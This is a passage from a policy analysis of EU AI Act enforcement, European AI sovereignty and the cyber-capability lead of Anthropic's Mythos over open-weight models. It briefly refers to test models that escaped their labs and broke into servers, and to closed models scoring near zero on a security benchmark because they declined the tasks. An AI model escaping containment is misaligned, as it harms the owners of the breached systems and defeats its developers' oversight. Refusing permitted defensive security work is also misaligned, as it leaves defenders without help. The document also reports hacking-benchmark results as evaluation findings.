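The dispute over these cases is about Article 2(8). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can act against a lab even during testing if the lab loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Both views are in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. A Commission official gave a slightly different account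 in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Both versions have the problem that the exemption depends on whether the lab has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and doesn't mention where the damage occurs. It isn't clear that a model that has never been on sale loses the exemption by breaking into someone's server. The Commission's question about victims in the EU also suggests that in October it still lacked evidence of the effect its reading requires.

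The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A lab that sells a model in the EU has to assess its risks, and under the code this includes the development stage. If the escaped models were on sale at the time or went on sale later, the escapes would be evidence of how well the labs had assessed those risks. Anthropic and OpenAI would find this hard to dispute, since both signed the code. The argument is much weaker for a prototype that the lab never released. The Commission would also have to show negligence to fine anyone, though a badly sealed test environment might be enough.

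### What could stop the Commission

A lab can avoid some of these powers by not offering a model in Europe, so the Act gives the Commission less power over models that labs withhold than over those they want to sell there. The most severe measure in Article 93, removing a model from the EU market, has no effect on a model that a lab has already kept out. A lab would lose its European sales if it left Europe altogether, but it can sell one model there and withhold another, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An EU official admitted to AFP, whose report The New Indian Express carried, that Europe could again have to wait for access to a new model.

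The US government could also forbid what the Commission demands. Under the June export control directive, Commission staff counted as foreign persons. If the Commerce Department had still been enforcing it in August, a demand for access to Mythos 5 would have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking an American order and risking a European fine. Article 101 does not say whether a lab could use such an order as a defence. A demand for the weights would make the conflict worse, because sending a copy to Brussels would clearly be an export, while lawyers doubt that foreigners' use of a hosted model is one.

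Washington might also retaliate with trade measures. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg notes that the planned AI proceedings could escalate tensions with the United States. A lab that expects the threat of retaliation to make the Commission back down has less reason to give way. But the Commission fined Google despite that risk, so labs have reason to take its threats seriously.

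Fines will come slowly. After the Commission opens proceedings, it must send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The lab can then go to court. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. Anthropic produced at least four versions of Mythos between April and December 2026, so a fine over access to one of them might come when nobody wanted that version, though it would still warn other labs. The emergency power is faster, but it requires an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, so a lab's refusal to admit testers might not justify using it.

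The AI Office is also small for the job. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, but AFP later put the total at around 125, so the counts evidently differ. Benifei wants the office to have political backing, independence and more technical staff. The technical staff would have to run difficult tests on models that few people outside the labs have used, and the office has no public record of doing so.

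Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares in July that she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". That six-month period ends on 2 February 2027, soon after the Commission is due to decide whether to open its first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

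## The view that Europe needs AI capability of its own

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a lab, but it gives Europe no model to use if a lab or its home government cuts off access. After the June shutdown, politicians who agree on little else concluded that Europe needed its own models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names several, including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

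*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar reactions elsewhere. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now as essential as electricity, and that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. She also thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. Only her first point supports building a European model, because one equally good at hacking would raise the same worry.

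European leaders differed over what European models were for. At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said, "This is no longer an access debate" (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). He wanted Europe to be able to act even if the rules changed overnight. On the same day, President Macron was still asking for access. He called the American order "strictly nationalist", though he thought it good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026).

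*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, cites two earlier cases in which foreigners lost access to American services. Adobe suspended its software in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order by President Trump, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost his American digital services when the United States sanctioned him. The council considers it risky for Europe to build only applications on top of other people's models. It wants European governments to reserve part of their public computing power for frontier research.

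Political scientists Igor Sevenard and Richard Cook argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that governing a technology is not the same as controlling the capabilities that make it powerful, and they show that the European Commission now largely agrees. In its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission warns that without its own capability Europe will depend on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It says that building frontier capacity would take hundreds of billions of euros, only partly from public funds, but that not building it might cost even more. The plan's blueprint for access is also meant to cover what to do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook want a European fallback good enough for industry, defence and research to carry on after another shutdown, but they don't ask Europe to outbuild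 the United States.

### What AI sovereignty means

Writers on AI sovereignty disagree about whether a country has to own its AI to be sovereign. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come closest to saying that it does. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and propose to measure it with two fractions, both still rough. The first is the share of a nation's AI computing power that comes from sovereign sources, and the second is the share of the frontier models available to it in each generation that are its own. A country that ran 80 per cent of its AI in its own data centres but used only foreign models would score 0.8 and 0. They compare AI with air power, where a country that can only buy fighter jets always depends on the seller.

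Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, has a looser definition. He calls a country digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to buy the rest (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). Bitkom has an interest in the matter, since it represents more than 2,200 companies that would like to supply those capabilities, but the definition is sensible and doesn't require a country to make everything.

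Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a formula. They give a country a score between 0 and 1 for its control of data (D), computing power (C), models (M) and norms (N), meaning how well AI reflects local languages and values. The sovereignty index is a weighted average of the four:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

Control of models (M) depends partly on data (D) multiplied by computing power (C), so a country gains little from buying machines if it has no good data to train on. Raising C from 0.2 to 0.6 adds four times as much to this part of M when D is 0.8 as when D is 0.2.

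They then ask how open a country should be to foreign models, clouds and research. Openness (O) runs from 0, complete isolation, to 1. Its benefits grow ever more slowly, as g × ln(1 + kO), while the risk from dependence grows steadily, as pO. If α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

If α is 0.5, g and λ are 1, k is 4 and p is 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a shutdown convinces the government that dependence is twice as risky, p becomes 1 and the best level falls to 0.25. It reaches 0 only when p is 2. Nobody can measure p, so a minister can't use the formula to decide how much to spend. But it does show that a shock like the one in June can justify a large cut in dependence without justifying isolation.

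### The Galileo precedent

Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system to avoid depending on America's GPS, and supporters of a European AI model can cite it as a precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from Galileo that no assurance from the state that controls such a system is fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

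The alliance survived Galileo, although the United States objected at first, partly because its signals might have made it harder for the American military to jam satellite navigation in a war. The two sides settled the dispute in a 2004 agreement on signals, and ordinary phones now use Galileo and GPS together. A European frontier model could likewise be worth having without replacing American ones.

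Galileo also shows that a state can own one layer of a system while depending on others for the rest. Europe launched many of the satellites on Russian Soyuz rockets. Europe lost that option after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 it put four satellites into orbit on rockets from the American company SpaceX.

The comparison with Galileo fails on cost. A navigation satellite works for more than a decade, and a better GPS does not make Galileo useless. A frontier model can fall behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new models at rising prices.

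### What it costs to keep up

The research group Epoch AI, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the slower rate, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG. A lab that paid $1 billion in 2027 would need $2.4 billion in 2028, $5.8 billion in 2029 and $13.8 billion in 2030 to keep its place. These figures exclude research staff, who account for between a quarter and half of development costs. Growth may be slowing as power and capital run short, so the later figures could be too high.

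Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a lab needs an eighth as much. As Woodward and Rogoyski put it, a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model would be good enough to translate documents or sort security alerts, but not to defend a network against an attacker who has this year's.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The fifty highest-ranked models are all American or Chinese. CFG puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 per cent. European AI start-ups received 6 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2023. EU pension funds put 0.018 per cent of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9 per cent for American pension funds.

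Money isn't enough either. AI Frontiers notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, but its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic in June.

### What Europe has committed

The EU's largest investment figures are targets. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion. The technology sovereignty package that the Commission published in early June aims for €422 billion over a decade for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not confirmed how it would finance this.

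The firmest plan is to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. The EU opened the call for bids on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*).

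National governments have pledged less than that total implies. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports, citing Politico, that 18 of the 27 member states had together pledged about €3 billion and nine had pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room. Each government must at least match the EU's contribution to its project, so €3 billion in national pledges would bring in at most another €3 billion from the EU, leaving the public total well short of €10 billion.

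Nobody has started building the gigafactories. The deadline for bids was 12 November, but the organisers have extended it to 30 December for the group of projects that includes Spain's. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Operators then have 18 months to open, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), so the first gigafactory may not be running until the second half of 2028. Until then Europe has 19 smaller "AI factories", at various stages of construction, and public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

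The table compares some of these plans with what others have. The chips differ in type and age, so the comparison is rough.

| Installation or purchase | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Training of Mistral Large 4, Europe's leading model | 4,000 |
| Mistral's purchase announced in March 2026 | 13,800 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | Over 100,000 |
| Colossus 2, the American company SpaceXAI's data centre | About 550,000, with plans for a million |

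If all seven gigafactories reached 100,000 chips each, together they would have only slightly more than one American company already has at Colossus 2. They would also run on imported hardware, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The US government can't switch off a chip in Barcelona the way it switched off Fable, but it could refuse to license further deliveries.

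Europeans also disagree about who should use the new data centres. The French AI and Digital Council warns that data centres on French soil will not reduce dependence if American companies take most of the capacity, and that Washington could still shut down an American service hosted in France. AI Frontiers sees American tenants as a source of leverage. A lab that needed European data centres would lobby harder against being cut off from Europe, and Anthropic was so short of capacity that by May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for space in a competitor's data centre. But a chip that Anthropic rents can't train a European model at the same time.

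Public purchasing is another weak point. Under the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues instead that the act is too strict, because its highest levels cover ownership and staff nationality, and that it would replace technological dependence with political isolation. This complaint is self-interested, since China would like to sell to Europe, but a rule on nationality would shut out suppliers that pose no particular risk.

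### Where Mistral stands

Any plan for a European frontier model currently depends on Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, from scratch in about two months on only 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release of the weights on 29 October.

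The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points on its general index, the best score for any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, with the best at 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Three more weeks of training improved the model, and Mistral now calls it the best open-weight model for coding. But in a blind comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 per cent of cases.

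Mistral's cybersecurity results matter more for the dispute over Mythos. The preview of Large 4 scored 82 per cent on one demanding test of security work, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 because they declined some of the tasks. A European security team with no vetted access to an American model could therefore get more help from Large 4 than from a stronger model that refuses to answer. Large 4 is still less skilled than Astra, scoring 16 per cent to Astra's 37 on another of the three tests. The finished version of Large 4 scores 51 on the combined cybersecurity index. Mistral says it leads open-weight rivals in defensive security, but the company's own chart shows two Chinese models ahead, at 56 and 57.

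Mistral has also raised a lot of money by European standards. In March it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). It later raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That €3 billion would cover less than three months of Anthropic's rent for the competitor's data centre.

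### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to its own frontier models. In August they proposed six cheaper layers of protection instead. The table lists these layers and the gaps that Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge or that the events of 2026 exposed.

| Layer | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access guaranteed by treaty or contract | Cut-offs without notice, criteria or remedy | A government that breaks its word, or forbids its lab to deliver |
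| Running models on one's own machines | Remote shutdown; foreign companies seeing sensitive data | Work that needs a closed model such as Mythos; the supply of new chips |
| Open-weight models in reserve | Loss of all hosted models at once | Tasks for which open models are too weak; makers who stop publishing weights |
| Pooled regional capability | Costs too high for one small state | Disputes among members; reliance on imported chips |
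| Talent | Inability to judge, adapt or operate a model | Experts who leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
| Basic security | Attacks through unpatched software and weak passwords | Attacks through flaws nobody has found yet |

The first layer is the only one that would bring a government the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want guarantees like those that states negotiate for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Europe has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print advanced chips. But Woodward and Rogoyski also use the example of Galileo to argue that such assurances are never fully credible. A treaty would make a cut-off more embarrassing and damaging for Washington, and perhaps rarer. A contract with a lab would do less, because no clause obliges the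 lab to disobey an order from its own government.

The second and third layers work only together, because a ministry needs both model weights and its own servers to run them on. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which most European states could afford. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to rehearse switching to an open model. They also want governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a download site. In July there were reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could have closed off some sources.

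The United States takes similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

Pooling resources is hard in a union where nine governments pledged nothing for the gigafactories. Building up talent also takes years. In June the German research centre DFKI and its French counterpart Inria were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre due to start work by the end of the year. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of national testing capacity and training at tens of millions of dollars a year.

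Basic security is probably the best-value layer. The AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The pair think a poor state would almost certainly get more protection from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model. But patching cannot stop attacks through unknown flaws, which Mythos is good at finding. Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy makes a country much harder to hurt, but they call the fallback models "a floor, not parity".

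### Options instead of ownership

Ren Ito, chairman of the Japanese company Sakana AI, argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026) that the push for national models solves the wrong problem. Technical leads vanish within months, he says, so a country that spends tens of billions on its own model may soon own an outdated one. He would rather have governments and companies able to switch among many frontier models, which would also deter others from cutting off access, since blocking one model would achieve little. They would need their own testers to judge which models are good and safe, and enough independence to make decisions without foreign companies interpreting their most sensitive data for them. Sakana advertises its own product as free of export control risk, so his argument also suits his business.

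The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and defines sovereignty as the ability to act with agency and choice. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) warns that although the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to reproduce Taiwan's advanced chip-making in Arizona, the factories there will be a generation behind Taiwan's by the time they are fully open. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of a race mainly serves the companies developing the technology. She suggested smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

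Events in June partly support Ito. European users who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, and AI Frontiers expected little economic damage for that reason. But within two weeks the White House was deciding who could have OpenAI's next model. A second American supplier helps Europe if the first goes bankrupt, but it may not help in a dispute with Washington, because both suppliers are under the same government.

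Having several options therefore protects a country from its main supplier's government only if at least one good model comes from another country. Now that usually means China, or France's Mistral, whose models are less capable. Someone has to build and own the alternatives that Ito wants Europe to choose among, so his argument supports paying for a European model that is good enough to switch to, but not for one that beats the American models. Such a model would be useful even if nobody preferred it, because any improvement in the next best option reduces what a government would concede for access to a withheld model.

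Canada's Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar point at the G7 summit. He said democracies should make sure they produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable.

### A European gatekeeper

Woodward and Rogoyski, who have the United States and China in mind, write that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier." The same would be true of France if Mistral caught up. When public security is at stake, EU law already lets a national government require an export licence for civilian technology with military uses, even if the technology is on no control list. The Netherlands has used export licences to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, after American pressure. A bank in Morocco or Brazil that relied on a hosted French model would have no more influence over the French government than a Portuguese bank has over the American one. EU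 law would give Poles and Finns some protection, but they would still depend on whoever wins the French presidential election in 2027.

Open weights take away most of this power, since neither Mistral nor the French government can recall Large 4 from people who have downloaded it. But Mistral can publish its weights partly because its models are not the most dangerous available. The company let cybersecurity specialists and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before it published the weights. If it ever trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos, publishing the weights would give it to criminals too. Withholding them would give Mistral and the French government the kind of control over access that Anthropic and the US government have.

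Some Europeans hope to avoid this by sharing control from the start. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common with one another on AI than with the United States or China, and should together build open technology that each can adapt. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. CFG proposes a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. It calls this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

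CERN is easy for countries to share because it publishes its results. The members of an AI version of CERN would have to decide which of its models to publish, which to withhold, and which outsiders could use the withheld ones. No single government could cut off the other members, but a country outside the group would still have to ask for access.

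## How much access is worth and how long the advantage lasts

What a country should concede for a withheld model depends on what it would lose without it and how soon a substitute will appear. In the bargaining example, A was that loss, and its value was assumed. Nobody can measure A for a real country, but testers have compared Mythos with its rivals on the same hacking tasks, and one software maker has published how many flaws it fixed with Mythos's help.

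### What Mythos added

In UK AISI's hacking puzzles, a model has to break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April, Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent on the expert puzzles, averaged over five attempts with up to 50 million tokens each. The puzzles test one skill at a time, so the institute also had models attack its simulated company network of about 20 machines. Only Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of that attack in April.

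The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview got further in its attacks as its token budget grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attack, and expected it to improve with a larger budget. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early. A country therefore can't always make up for a weaker model by paying to run it longer.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. At the earlier pace of progress, a model this good would have arrived in November. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes attacks. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, though a working attack helps them by proving that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thought the advance in finding flaws might be smaller, so seven months may overstate what a country without Mythos was missing.

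Mozilla scanned its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws. Later the same year, it tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that the model had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The company said it had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the twelvefold increase in flaws found both to much better models and to improvements in Mozilla's methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. Mythos therefore accounts for only part of the gain, and an agency with the same access but without those methods would presumably find fewer flaws.

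The monthly totals also indicate that Mozilla would have made Firefox a good deal safer in April 2026 without Mythos. Mozilla fixed 31 security flaws in Firefox in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and Mythos found 271 of the 423, according to *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026). Other sources, including other AI models, found the remaining 152, which is nearly five times the total of a year earlier.

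Buntz also plays down how serious the 271 bugs were because only three got their own entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, but one entry can cover many bugs, so the number of entries is a poor measure of severity. Mozilla's published sample includes several bugs it rated as high severity, one of them 20 years old, and others that might have let a malicious web page break out of the part of the browser meant to contain it. However, Mozilla doesn't say which of these Mythos found.

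*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) cites the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing as the head start that defenders gained. That figure counts flaws found, whether or not anyone has repaired them, and an unrepaired flaw still endangers everyone who runs the software.

In June, when Anthropic wanted its models switched back on, it found that weaker models could reproduce the flaws in dispute. This is evidence that Mythos mattered less, because a country without Anthropic's newest models lost nothing on those tasks. But the flaws were minor and already known, so the finding is weak evidence of what the unfiltered model can discover in software that nobody has examined closely.

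The better evidence came in July, when the British and American government testers wrote that completing the simulated network attack was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". In April only Mythos Preview had completed it, but by July four publicly released closed models had. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those models would have got less help than the testers did. A government without Mythos could find a substitute, but it needed vetted access from another American lab to use the substitute's full skill.

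### How far behind the open-weight models are

A country that wants a substitute no lab or government can switch off has to look at open-weight models. The most careful comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July.

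One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into an attack. Crashing the program is an early stage, and running code of the attacker's choice is the last and most serious. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

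On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The testers called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests. The results are also out of date, because Moonshot published the weights of a much better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

The gap had started to close before then. In August the Chinese lab Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's researchers ran it on ExploitBench ten times per flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six in 410 is too small to show that either model is better. GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, which is work a defender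 would want it to do.

Anthropic's timing estimate now looks too slow. In June it said that many other companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months. On this one test, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in under five months, although "many" companies had not. Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and benefits if people think they are dangerous, but CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published in September, also ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking skill.

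GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but remained well behind the newest closed models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, somewhat different assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

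Several groups have turned such results into a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open-weight one:

- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking puzzles, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks.
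- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times.
- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, measured the same model for Epoch AI in October and got six to seven months.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability instead of hacking. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models on public sale.

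NIST and Epoch AI evidently disagree about the same model, probably because they used different tests. Raschka's estimate of the lag is shorter partly because it covers everything a model can do, and perhaps partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the models in the other estimates. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that anyone can pay to use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real lag could therefore be longer for a government that wants a withheld model.

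### ENISA's 93 days

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the Commission confirmed on 10 September, 93 days later, that ENISA had it, after the dispute over terms and the American restrictions. If the lead of the best closed models in cybersecurity lasts six to seven months (about 183 to 213 days), ENISA waited through 44 to 51 per cent of it. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

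| Estimate | What it compares | Length of the lead | Share gone after 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, on GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months | 76 per cent |
| UK AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 44 to 76 per cent |
| Lee and Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 44 to 51 per cent |
| Raschka, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | All of it |

(It is a coincidence that Raschka's lag in early December is exactly as long as ENISA's wait.)

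This calculation assumes that an open-weight model will take as long to match Mythos 5 as GLM-5.3 took to match earlier models. It could take more or less time. UK AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On the other hand, the lag in cybersecurity may have shrunk since Lee and Barry published, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out afterwards.

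It also assumes that the lead began on 9 June. The EU had been asking about Mythos Preview since April, and the 156 days from the model's announcement on 7 April to 10 September are 73 to 85 per cent of a six-to-seven-month lead. And it treats every week of access as equally valuable, when the first weeks with a new model are probably worth the most because nobody has yet found the easier flaws.

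Finally, the calculation measures ENISA's wait against open-weight models only, although OpenAI had offered EU bodies GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra by September. To the extent that the agency used those models, it could find flaws while it waited. It still lost the chance to examine Mythos itself, but for defensive work "half the lead" is an upper estimate of the damage.

### Access or repair

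The lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before criminals have an equally good model, which UK AISI calls "preparation time". Whether Europe could have benefited from more of this time depends on how fast Europeans install patches. ENISA found that 45 per cent of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches. These companies run other organisations' computers, so one slow provider can leave many clients exposed.

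Lee and Barry estimate that an open-weight model should match Mythos 5 between 9 December and 9 January, 90 to 121 days after ENISA got access. If the agency had found a serious flaw within a week and the software's maker had needed a month to write a fix, service providers would then have had 53 to 84 days to install it. Of those providers, 45 per cent need more than 90 days. With access on 9 June, they would have had 146 to 177 days, enough for a company that takes four months but perhaps not for one that takes six.

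So slow repair made the delay in access more harmful, at least for flaws that only ENISA was looking for. Those are mostly in software that Europeans use and Americans don't, such as a national health records system or a bank's own payment code. For Windows, Linux and the big browsers, ENISA's wait probably did Europe very little harm, because Glasswing's American members were already repairing them. If a provider in Lyon takes four months to install a Microsoft update, ENISA's access to Mythos makes no difference to the provider's clients. Most organisations depend heavily on such common software, so slow repair seems to be a bigger problem for most of them than delayed access.

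Finding flaws faster can make slow repair more dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix between the day developers add it and the day users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Since an AI model can now do most of the work of turning a fix into an attack, finding and fixing more flaws also creates more chances to attack users who have not installed the fixes.

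It is still worth looking for flaws, because attackers will find many of the same ones with their own models. But a government that gets access to Mythos and does nothing about patching gets only part of the protection. In late October, emergency response teams were struggling with a wave of critical flaws that became known as "Black October" and included one in the software-development platform GitLab, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, and expected the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off. Nobody has shown how much of that wave came from AI models, let alone open-weight ones.

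### When each new model reopens the gap

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that the fight over access no longer mattered. It agreed with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that nobody could keep strong hacking ability away from bad actors any longer. Three days earlier, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) had described the excitement over GLM-5.2, which matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks. But UK AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 at hacking, and a month later Kimi K3 was still far behind the leaders. Uren was right about where things were heading but early about Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 matched on one test in August, after Anthropic had replaced it.

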